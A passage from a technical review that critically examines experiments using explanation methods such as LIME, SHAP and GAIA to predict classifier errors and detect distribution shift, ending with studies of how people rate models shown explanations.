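| HotpotQA | 63.1 / 75.7 | 64.5 / 76.8 | 64.7 / 76.6 | 65.3 / 77.8 | 65.7 / 78.2 |

Adding LIME attributions to the control raised accuracy by 6.7 points on SQuAD-Adv, 0.8 on TriviaQA and 1.0 on HotpotQA. Over 20 random splits of the data, the standard deviations of these gains were 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The attributions therefore helped on all three datasets, but the improvement was large only on SQuAD-Adv. There, the quarter of answers with the highest LIME-based scores averaged an F1 of 92.3, about the same as the model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD. The top quarter by raw confidence averaged 72.4.

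### Why the gain was large only with distractors

Every passage in SQuAD-Adv has a distractor, so the presence of one does not show which answers are wrong. Finding the errors requires knowing which predictions depend on the distractor, just as it requires knowing which depend on the tag when hospital B prints it on every film. The control uses only the kinds of words in the input, while the attributions indicate which of those words affected the answer.

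Raw confidence was also a weak baseline on SQuAD-Adv. Predicting that every answer was right would have been accurate about 62% of the time, almost the same as using confidence. Distractors are written to look like good answers, so the model can be confident when it chooses one.

The forest's most important feature on SQuAD-Adv was the attribution to proper nouns in the question. Ye and Durrett explain that distractors typically contain the wrong names, so a model that relies on the names in the question is more likely to be right. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most important features were the model's answer probabilities. Errors on these datasets probably have many causes, such as a missed reasoning step or unfamiliar wording, so no single pattern of attributions would reveal them all.

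### Language inference and the need for a control

Ye and Durrett also took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to two different tasks. The QNLI task is to determine whether a sentence answers a question, and the MRPC task is to determine whether two sentences are paraphrases. The model was right on 50.5% of the QNLI examples and 57.2% of the MRPC examples.

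| Task | Raw confidence | All class probabilities | Control without attributions | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 50.5 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MRPC | 57.0 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 |

The numbers are again the accuracy of predicting whether the model is right. Each task has only two answers, so anyone who knows that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. The forest was therefore in effect a new classifier for the task, and on QNLI it could often find the right answer by counting the words shared by the question and sentence.

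Only 1.0 point of the 24.5-point improvement on QNLI came from the attributions. Without the control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from them.

### Applying the error predictor to another shift

Ye and Durrett trained the forest on one shifted dataset and applied it to another, as a hospital might need to do if it had labels from one new site but not from the next. Trained on TriviaQA and applied to HotpotQA, the LIME version had an area under the coverage–F1 curve of 77.0, compared with 75.7 for raw confidence. In the other direction, the areas were 77.9 and 76.7, respectively.

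The forests did not transfer to or from SQuAD-Adv. A forest trained on SQuAD-Adv and applied to HotpotQA had an area under the curve of 71.4, lower than both raw confidence and the control without attributions (74.1). Forests trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA did worse than raw confidence on SQuAD-Adv. The large gain in the main experiment therefore depended on labelled examples with distractors.

A second transfer test was more favourable. The researchers trained the forest on 1,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one shifted dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of ordinary questions and questions from a different shift. The LIME version beat the control in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 6.6 points of area. The largest gains came when the unseen shift was SQuAD-Adv, whose distractors the forest had never seen. The model usually answers ordinary questions correctly, and they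 made up half the test, so some of the gain may come from distinguishing them from questions with distractors. This distinction would also help a hospital that receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar films.

### Other uses for the 500 labels

An engineer who can change the model could use the same 500 labels to fine-tune it, continuing its training on the new data. Ye and Durrett compared this with their method. They calculated the area under the curve for fine-tuning by ranking the fine-tuned model's answers by raw confidence.

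| Shifted data | Area, original model with LIME | Area, fine-tuned model | F1 on all questions, original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 83.9 | 92.7 | 68.0 → 84.3 |
| TriviaQA | 78.7 | 77.6 | 62.1 → 64.0 |
| HotpotQA | 78.2 | 82.5 | 66.3 → 70.8 |

Fine-tuning was much better on SQuAD-Adv, where explanations had helped most. The fine-tuned model averaged an F1 of 84.3 when it answered every question, while the original model with LIME reached 84.2 only when it declined to answer half the questions. Fine-tuning also did better on HotpotQA and on both language-inference tasks (80.7% against 75.0% on QNLI, and 79.1% against 73.6% on MRPC), but it was slightly worse on TriviaQA.

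The researchers did not train an error predictor for the fine-tuned models, so this comparison doesn't show whether explanations are useful after fine-tuning. A customer who can only send queries to someone else's model cannot fine-tune it, but could still use the labels to correct the confidence score, so the relevant figure for that customer is the gain over the control.

Attributions may be more useful when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled examples from TriviaQA or HotpotQA, both forests without attributions did worse than raw confidence, while the forest with LIME attributions slightly outperformed it (77.2 against 76.7 on TriviaQA).

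The method takes a lot of compute because LIME runs the model 2,048 times for each question. The control does not use these runs. A stronger control would compute a simple score from the same masked copies, such as how often the answer stays the same. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain required attributions to particular words and how much came from querying the model repeatedly.

### Five explanation methods on six shifts

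In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) extended the experiment to more datasets and to explanation methods that use a model's attention or gradients. They again trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and gave the error predictor 500 labelled examples. They compared the predictor only with raw confidence, and did not test a repaired score, a feature-space score or a control without attributions.

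They also tried to improve the model itself by training it on extra questions. Large language models wrote these by altering the original questions, for instance by changing the topic. The last two columns of the table are for a model trained with questions from LLaMA, one of these language models. All the numbers in the table show how accurately each method predicts whether an answer is right.

| Shifted data | Original: confidence | Original: SHAP | Original: four other methods | Improved: confidence | Improved: SHAP |
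|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 64.2 | 75.0 | 65.1–66.0 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 72.0 | 71.7–73.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 63.3 | 62.4–63.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Natural Questions | 68.6 | 76.9 | 76.6–76.9 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| NewsQA | 68.0 | 70.9 | 71.5–72.0 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| BioASQ | 63.3 | 69.9 | 70.4–71.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

For the original model, SHAP's apparent gain of up to 12 points is over a weak baseline, raw confidence. On TriviaQA, the original model answered only 39% of questions exactly right, so predicting that every answer was wrong would have been correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than using raw confidence.

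The five explanation methods gave similar results on every dataset except SQuAD-Adv. They may all have captured the same information, or most of the gain may have come from other features that the error predictors shared. The second possibility is plausible because in Ye and Durrett's experiment on TriviaQA, the control accounted for 4.2 points of the 5.0-point difference between LIME and raw confidence.

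On SQuAD-Adv, the methods other than SHAP raised the area under the curve from 68.5 to about 78, but Ye and Durrett's control reached a similar 77.4 without attributions. SHAP scored 9 points higher than those methods, a gain that is harder to explain without the attributions. One possible reason for SHAP's advantage is that it masks words and records how the output changes, as LIME does, while the other methods rely on attention or gradients.

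Standard faithfulness scores would not have predicted this advantage. For the original model on SQuAD-Adv, SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.34, within the other methods' range of 0.33 to 0.38, and a sufficiency of 0.40, compared with 0.39 for the others. When Sachdeva and colleagues compared models instead of explanation methods, error predictors did better with models whose explanations had higher sufficiency.

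Improving the model reduced the gain from SHAP on all six datasets. The gain fell from 8.3 points to 1.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 2.9 to 0.1 on NewsQA. It was still 7.8 points on SQuAD-Adv and 5.3 on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. On some shifts, therefore, training a better model provided much of the benefit that explanations had seemed to add, and it required no labels from the new setting.

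### Attribution-based confidence

A different approach uses attributions to decide which parts of an input to change. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues define a confidence score that needs neither labels nor training data. It starts from the attribution $A_j$ of each feature $x_j$, for example from integrated gradients, and gives the feature a probability

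$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

The method makes many copies of the input and, in each copy, sets features chosen with these probabilities to a neutral value such as black. The score is the fraction of copies to which the model gives the same label as the original input.

With integrated gradients and a neutral value of zero, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient along the path from the neutral input to the real one. The authors use it to approximate how sensitive the output is to the feature. Suppose three features have values 1, 2 and 1 and attributions 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratios and the probabilities are then both 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If each copy changes one feature and only changing the first flips the label, the score will be about 0.4.

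This is a form of perturbation consistency in which the attribution determines which features are changed. The paper does not report the natural control, which would change the same number of randomly chosen features.

Jha and colleagues tested a network trained on handwritten digits. Accuracy and the new score both fell as they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees. They also tested the network on pictures of clothing and letters, which belong to none of its classes. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. Neither experiment shows how well the score separates right from wrong predictions on shifted inputs, because the clothing and letters test out-of-distribution detection and the rotation results are mainly averages.

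The paper compares the score with a repaired confidence on the rotated digits only by plotting the two distributions. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers asked for the AUROC for identifying misclassified examples. The authors' reply included a comparison, but the reviewer still found it unclear whether the method did better than Platt scaling, a form of recalibration that includes temperature scaling as a special case. The published paper reports no AUROC and no comparison with a feature-space score.

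The score also does not distinguish good evidence from bad. Masking the hospital tag might flip a grade that depends on it, and masking the joint might flip a sound grade in the same way. Both grades would get a low score because each depends on a small part of the film. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that developers using the score in a safety argument would also have to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate, and would probably need a separate check on the system's environment.

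### Concept-based failure detection

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduces ORCA, a method that predicts errors from concepts instead of pixels, using the image–text model CLIP. Each class gets a list of $K$ visual concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. ORCA ranks the concepts of all the classes by how well they match the image and keeps the top $K$. In its simplest version, it predicts the class with the most concepts in the top $K$, and its confidence is that class's share of them. If $K$ is 10 and the top 10 contains seven ship concepts and three aeroplane concepts, it predicts "ship" with a confidence of 0.7.

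A version that gives more weight to higher-ranked concepts did best on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that the authors consider out-of-distribution for CLIP. With one of the two networks they tested, its AUROC for ranking failures was 0.776, compared with 0.764 for CLIP's ordinary confidence. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, it accepted 71% of wrong ones, while ordinary confidence accepted 80%. On RESISC45, another satellite dataset, its AUROC with the same network was 0.782, slightly below the 0.784 of a version of CLIP that averages several descriptions of each class.

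The baselines were raw confidence and two other scores computed from the class probabilities. One of them divides the logits by a temperature of 1,000. This does not count as recalibration because the temperature is a fixed default, not a value fitted to match accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a feature-space score.

ORCA also changes the predictions. On EuroSAT it was right on 50.0% of images, compared with 41.1% for ordinary CLIP, so the two AUROC values are measured on different sets of errors. A closer comparison is with a classifier that averages the match over each class's concepts, which was right on 48.5% of images and had an AUROC of 0.739. ORCA's AUROC was 0.037 higher, which suggests that the mixture of concepts in the top list contains information that averaging loses.

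This information depends on the listed concepts belonging to more than one class. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP confidently labels a ship near a road as a car. ORCA's list contains concepts for both cars and trucks, so its confidence is lower. If a spurious feature activated the concepts of only one class, ORCA would be confident in the wrong answer too.

### Recent work and missing comparisons

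Some newer studies of explanations examine errors without trying to predict them. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes images in words and tests the descriptions on 100 misclassified images per model. When a model mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the explanation mentioned "wetland habitat", the usual background of herons in the training data. But the test started from images already known to be misclassified. To predict errors, a user would also need to know how often such an explanation accompanies a correct prediction.

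*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces a vision-language model's answers to influential training examples. It compares one right answer with one wrong answer. The influential examples match the relevant evidence when the answer is right, but match something else that stands out in the image when it is wrong. Two cases are enough to suggest a feature to test, but too few to give an error rate.

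Other researchers have trained error predictors on signals besides explanations. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) uses features based on the probability a language model assigns to each part of its input. Predictors using these features outperform those using the usual probability scores, most clearly for small models. For image classifiers, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compare the activity in several layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class, and report that this outperforms existing detectors on two networks.

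None of the four experiments with explanations tested them against a feature-space score, such as the feature distance that Shin and Kim propose. Only Ye and Durrett separated the contribution of attributions from the contributions of the other features and the labels. Their result is therefore the best evidence that explanations can add to a repaired confidence score, but it doesn't show whether a feature-space score would have identified the same errors.

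### From a machine reader to a human one

The random forest's success does not show that people could use the same information, and the same is true of the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained to read explanations. The forest had 163 features for each question and learned to weigh them from 500 answers marked right or wrong. A person usually sees one explanation at a time and may never find out whether the prediction was right.

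An explanation may also give a person information that the forest does not receive. Ye and Durrett's method adds up attributions by word type, so "Vienna" and "Dresden" count equally as proper nouns. A reader can see which name the model relied on and may know that it is the wrong one. An explanation could therefore help people even if it does not improve the forest's predictions.

When a machine does extract the information, users may not need to see the explanation. The engineer can give them the improved confidence score, and they can apply a threshold to it as usual. She could also turn a strong pattern into advice, such as distrusting answers when the model has ignored the names in the question. Showing an explanation alongside the improved score would then help only if it contained information that the forest had missed.

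## Experiments on detecting shift from explanations and from confidence

Ye and Durrett's error predictor needed 500 labelled examples from the new setting. An engineer without labels can still check whether the new data differ from the old. A shift across a whole batch, such as last month's films, gives her reason to investigate the network, while a single film unlike anything in the training data gives her reason to withhold the prediction for that film. Researchers have used explanations to detect both, mostly with tabular data for batches and photographs for single inputs.

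### Comparing SHAP values between two batches

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, describe a detector for tabular data, such as census records with one column per feature. It works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for the model's predictions on reference data. These come from the old setting, but the developer must have kept them out of training, because a model can behave differently on examples it has learned from.
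2. Compute SHAP values for the predictions on the new batch. Neither of these steps needs labels.
3. Put both sets of SHAP values in one table, with a row for each case and a mark that says whether the case is old or new.
4. Train a second classifier on half the rows to predict the mark from the SHAP values.
5. Measure this classifier's AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the second classifier cannot distinguish old attributions from new ones. A value clearly above 0.5 indicates explanation shift. If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed.

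To apply this to the knee network, suppose each film is a row with two features, the tag and the state of the joint, and the network uses only the tag. It gives tagged films a 0.95 probability of arthritis and the others 0.05. Half the films at the first hospital have the tag, so the base value is 0.50 and the tag's SHAP value is either +0.45 or −0.45. At hospital B every film has the tag, so the value is always +0.45. A random film from hospital B has a higher value than a random film from the first hospital half the time and ties with it otherwise, so the AUROC is 0.75. The tag's coefficient would be large and the joint's would be zero, which would give an engineer who had never thought about the tag a reason to look at it.

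How far the AUROC must rise above 0.5 to be convincing depends on the number of rows. With $m$ old and $n$ new rows in the test half and no shift, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

If there is no shift, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.013 with 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows, and 0.058 with 50 of each. An AUROC of 0.60 is therefore strong evidence of a shift in the larger batch and weak evidence in the smaller one. In both cases, it is of little use for judging any single row, because old and new attributions still overlap heavily.

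### Shifts in attributions, predictions and errors

A change in a prediction always changes at least one SHAP value, because the values add up to the prediction minus the base value. Mougan and colleagues prove this for pairs of inputs. It extends to batches, because the SHAP values and the base value determine the predictions. If the distribution of predictions has changed, the distribution of SHAP values must have changed too.

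The argument requires the same base value for both batches. Suppose a model outputs its only feature, and that feature is 2 higher for every new case. With the old average as the base value, every SHAP value rises by 2. If the engineer recomputes the average on the new batch, the SHAP values look the same as before and no longer show the shift.

Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample to the converse. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is independently uniform between 1 and 2. The best possible model is $f = x_1 + x_2$. In the new data, the two features swap ranges.

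| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Range of $x_2$ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |
| Mean squared error | Variance of the noise | Variance of the noise |

For example, the old input (0.3, 1.6) and the new input (1.6, 0.3) both get a prediction of 1.9. The SHAP values are −0.2 and 0.1 for the old input and 1.1 and −1.2 for the new one. The old and new ranges of SHAP values do not overlap, so the detector has an AUROC of 1. The distribution of predictions stays the same, triangular with a peak at 2 (the paper calls it uniform, but this doesn't affect the argument). The model also remains the best possible one, so the detector correctly flags a shift that does not harm the predictions.

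The same alarm would sound if the model had failed. Models built from decision trees usually cannot extrapolate. A tree model trained on the old data would treat every new $x_1$ as if it were about 1, and every new $x_2$ likewise, and would predict about 2 for every case. Its mean squared error would rise by 1/6, the variance of $x_1 + x_2$. The SHAP values would be about 0.5 and −0.5, at the edges of their old ranges, so the AUROC would again be close to 1. (Mougan and colleagues report unchanged predictions in a simulation that they describe as using boosted trees. A linear model would give that result, but ordinary trees should not.)

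A model can also fail undetected. Suppose the inputs keep their old ranges but the label becomes $x_1 + x_2 + 1$. The predictions are now too low by 1 on average, but the inputs, predictions and SHAP values keep the same distributions. This is concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the inputs, and no method can detect it from unlabelled inputs alone.

The hospital tag can cause a similar failure even when the inputs do change. Suppose a new hospital tags half its films, as the first one did, but regardless of diagnosis. The network's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. The tag's SHAP value is still +0.45 on half the films and −0.45 on the other half, so detecting the shift from SHAP values gives an AUROC of 0.5. Confidence also stays at 0.95 on every film. A detector that took the films themselves as input could detect that tags now appear beside healthy joints. The attributions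 don't show this because the network ignores the joint.

Once the model and the reference data are fixed, SHAP values depend only on the inputs. Any shift in the explanations is therefore also a shift in the inputs, and a perfect test on the inputs would detect it. Explanations can still help by making a shift easier to find in limited data, or by filtering out changes that don't affect the model. Mougan and colleagues demonstrate the filtering by adding 1 to a feature unrelated to the label. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same.

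The claims for this detector have become more modest. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Explanation Shift*, an early workshop version, that explanation shift could detect and quantify a loss of predictive performance. In their example of a changed relation between inputs and label, they had to train a second model on the new labels and compare its attributions with those of the first. An engineer with those labels could measure the error directly, although the comparison might still help her see what had changed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) state in the next version, also titled *Explanation Shift*, that the method cannot predict loss of performance.

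### Experiments with batch detectors

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with seven others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of one variable, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. Two other methods train a classifier to tell old data from new, as their own detector does, but on the inputs or the predictions. Another tracks the model's uncertainty, and another tracks the order of its most important features.

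The first experiment used a synthetic dataset in which the label was $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and the shift was a growing correlation $\rho$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the second, the researchers trained income models on records of white Americans and then added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table shows the correlation between each detector's output and the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

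| Detector | Invented data | Income, logistic regression | Income, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance of predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
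| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Only the SHAP detector did very well in all three columns, but it beat the best rival in each column by little or not at all. On the income data, a plain KS test on the inputs did as well without any explanations. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), calls the difference between the two statistically insignificant. The Wasserstein distance of the predictions was close behind in every column.

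A KS test on the inputs is poorly suited to detecting the shift in the synthetic data because a correlation between features leaves the distribution of each feature unchanged. In a related simulation with a correlation of 0.2 and 50,000 samples, the test found no significant difference in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the p-values for the SHAP values were below $10^{-147}$.

The classifier on inputs may have done poorly because of the type of classifier used, rather than because the inputs lack evidence of the shift. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression for their own detector in this experiment. If the model learns the label exactly, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2 / 2$, whose average rises from 0 to $\rho/2$, and a logistic regression can easily detect this change. A logistic regression on the raw inputs can only use a weighted sum of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.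 That sum is symmetric around zero with or without the correlation, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. If the detector on inputs was also a logistic regression, it could not have succeeded. A fairer comparison would use boosted trees on the inputs, or give the logistic regression the product $x_1 x_2$ as an extra column.

Correlation with the size of the shift is also a weak measure of success. A detector whose AUROC rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.502 would have a correlation of 1, but nobody could use it. An engineer needs the false alarm rate and the number of rows required to detect a shift of a given size. When Asian Americans made up half of the new income data, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and detector. That is high enough to detect a shift in a large batch but far too low to pick out individuals.

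Some results depend on access to the model. Decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift on the same income data, while more complex models did. A test on the inputs alone gives the same result for all of these models.

The coefficients can point to a cause. For a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict incomes above $50,000, the detector found the least shift in California in 2018 and the most in Puerto Rico, where the attributions to place of birth had changed most. Someone could then check whether the model's use of birthplace makes sense in Puerto Rico. But the result is sensitive to details. For a model that predicts commutes of over 20 minutes, the 2023 version of the paper identifies Puerto Rico and citizenship, while the thesis identifies Kansas and place of birth.

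### Tracking error instead of shift

None of these scores compares an alarm with the model's error. Another chapter of Mougan Navarro's thesis makes that comparison for models that predict a number, but it doesn't include the explanation shift detector. For each feature in eight public datasets, he sorted the cases by that feature, trained a model on the middle third and tested it on all three thirds. He then slid a window of 50 cases across the sorted data and checked which monitor rose and fell with the mean squared error.

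The proposed monitor estimates uncertainty by refitting the model on many random resamples of the training data and measuring the width of the interval that contains 95% of the resulting predictions. On average, this width tracked the error better than two common tests on the inputs for every type of model except random forests, where it did about as well as the better test. The input tests detected the shifts easily but did not show when performance deteriorated.

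Uncertainty was among the weakest detectors of shift in the table above, so a measure can detect shift well but predict error poorly, or the reverse. An explanation shift detector meant to warn of classifier errors would have to improve on the drop in average confidence, which Guillory and colleagues used to predict the drop in accuracy.

The thesis bases its alarm on uncertainty and uses explanations afterwards to help a person look for the cause. A second model learns to predict the uncertainty from the inputs, and its SHAP values show which features the uncertainty depends on.

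### Flagging single images with attribution gradients

A hospital that receives a hip X-ray by mistake needs a method that can flag that single image. Jinggang Chen and colleagues (2023) propose one in *GAIA*, based on the gradients used to compute many heat maps. They observed that these maps usually highlight the object in a familiar photograph but look scattered when the photograph shows something outside the network's classes.

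The method uses the network's internal feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that responds to some pattern in the image. The method computes the derivative of a class score with respect to every number in a grid, as a gradient map does with respect to every pixel. The method has two versions.

GAIA-Z measures the fraction of derivatives in each feature map that are not zero, then combines these fractions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Many derivatives are exactly zero on familiar images and far fewer are on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar images tend to score higher. Suppose a network has two maps with four derivatives each. A familiar image with one non-zero derivative in the first map and none in the second scores 0.25. An unfamiliar image with three in the first and two in the second scores $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.90$.

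GAIA-A detects feature maps with an unusually large average derivative. It computes an inner average, from the chosen layers to the last feature map, and an output average, from the last feature map to the class probabilities. It then divides the size of the inner average by the square root of the size of the output average.

The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from images of unknown classes, averaged over four or five sets of unknown-class images. "Softmax" is the ordinary confidence score.

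| Familiar images and network | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

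Both versions had a higher average AUROC than all three standard scores in every row, but they were not always the best methods. On ImageNet, ASH, a score that uses the network's internal activity, reached 0.93. GAIA-Z's performance also varied with the type of unfamiliar image. With WideResNet-40 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.73 on TinyImageNet images, while ordinary confidence scored 0.78.

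If 100 of 1,000 images belong to no known class, and the operator sets each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, each method wrongly flags 45 of the 900 familiar images. Based on the ImageNet figures, ordinary confidence detects an average of 23 of the 100 unfamiliar images, GAIA-A detects 63 and ASH detects 68.

### How much of the gain comes from explanations

Jinggang Chen and colleagues tested the parts of GAIA-A separately on ImageNet. Using only the gradients for the predicted class, as a heat map usually does, gave an AUROC of 0.78, slightly below the 0.79 of ordinary confidence. The inner part alone reached 0.85, the output part alone 0.84, and the combination 0.92.

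The output part is closely related to confidence. It starts from the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. With $C$ classes, the derivative of this sum with respect to the logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c = 1 - C\,p_j$$

With 1,000 classes, this is −949 when the predicted class has a confidence of 0.95 and −299 when it has a confidence of 0.30. A confident prediction tends to have a larger output part and, because GAIA-A divides by that part, a lower abnormality score. GAIA-A therefore appears to combine gradient information with something close to confidence, although the paper does not describe it this way. Its success is evidence that gradients contain information that confidence lacks, but not that heat maps alone detect unfamiliar images better than confidence does.

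The comparison is fair in that all methods use the same trained networks, none is tuned on unfamiliar images, and the alternatives to GAIA include distances in feature space, which the experiments on predicting errors lacked. But it evaluates each score separately and does not test whether adding GAIA to energy or a feature distance improves detection. The claim that GAIA has no settings to tune is also too strong, because someone has to choose the layers. The ImageNet results use only the last block of layers, which gave GAIA-A an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.909 for all blocks.

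Results for the rivals also depend on the set-up. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), which proposes another gradient-based detector, reports results for the same four sets of unfamiliar images as the ImageNet experiment. Its averages for softmax and energy, 0.79 and 0.85, are similar to those in that experiment. Its results for the Mahalanobis distance differ widely, at 0.81 against 0.46 on iNaturalist and 0.33 against 0.72 on photographs of textures. A large lead over the Mahalanobis distance in one paper may therefore not hold for another network or implementation.

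All of GAIA's results above come from its inventors, who also report that it performs worse on transformers. They attribute this to the difficulty of applying existing attribution methods to transformers. This limits GAIA's use, since many current image models are transformers.

GAIA was tested on images that belonged to none of the network's classes, so its results do not show whether it would flag shifted inputs that the network gets wrong. Standard detection scores missed most unseen subtypes, and GAIA may too. Like a feature distance, it could also fail to flag an image of a healthy knee with a tag.

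### What an operator can do with an alarm

After a batch alarm, an engineer can pause the network or have a radiologist label a sample of the new films. With 100 labels, the engineer can estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, which the alarm alone does not allow. If the coefficients point to the tag, she can also test whether the network relies on it by pasting it onto untagged films. She still cannot tell which predictions to reject.

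When a single film triggers an alarm, the hospital can refer it to a radiologist. If the film shows an unusual knee rather than a hip, the network may have been right, in which case the referral wastes the radiologist's time. If unusual films account for few of the errors, most errors will not trigger an alarm.

Neither action requires anyone to read an explanation. GAIA reduces thousands of gradients to one number, which doesn't show an operator what in the image led to the prediction. It is better described as an error signal that uses the mathematics of explanation methods, and it should be compared with energy and feature distances on that basis. The SHAP detector's AUROC also doesn't show what led to a prediction. The detector's coefficients identify features that a person can judge, but they explain why two batches differ, not why any one prediction is right or wrong.

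*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores an input by its distance from a counterfactual, an example that would get a different prediction, and can show the user that example as an explanation. The experiments measure this distance in the network's internal representation, so the score is effectively a feature distance. For the hip X-ray, the counterfactual might be a knee X-ray with a different grade. A radiologist would see the mistake at once, but she would also see it from the hip X-ray alone. To test whether the explanation helps, an experiment would have to give some people only the alarm and others the alarm with the counterfactual, then compare their decisions.

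## Experiments with people who see explanations on shifted inputs

Even when an explanation contains information about errors, people may misread it, or trust the network more just because they were given an explanation. Several experiments have measured how people respond to explanations when judging either a whole model or single predictions.

### Rating a model for deployment

Adebayo and colleagues followed their computer measurements of planted features with an experiment on 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some ratings were for a normal model and others for a model that relied on a planted feature.

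The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores or influential training images. In the control condition, participants saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
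|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the model conclusively.

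The ratings from unwarned participants are somewhat more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. The spurious model's median rating was 4 in the control condition and 3 with each type of explanation, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its median of 4, so participants may have noticed something wrong with the spurious one. With influential training images, both models had a median of 3, which looks like general caution.

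But a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence. The median can drop from 4 to 3 when the share of a group choosing 4 or more falls from 51% to 49%. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, so a gap of this size can appear even when participants see no explanations, though here it was in the wrong direction. Participants were also asked for their reasons, but the paper reports only their ratings. Someone who gave a 3 might have spotted the planted feature or simply found the heat map confusing.

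The warning did not visibly improve people's ability to distinguish the two models. With SmoothGrad, it did not change either median. With TCAV, it lowered both medians by one point, which left the gap between them unchanged but moved the spurious model's median below the midpoint. That caution would help a hospital keep out defective networks, but the hospital would also reject more sound ones.

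### Young defendants and short biographies

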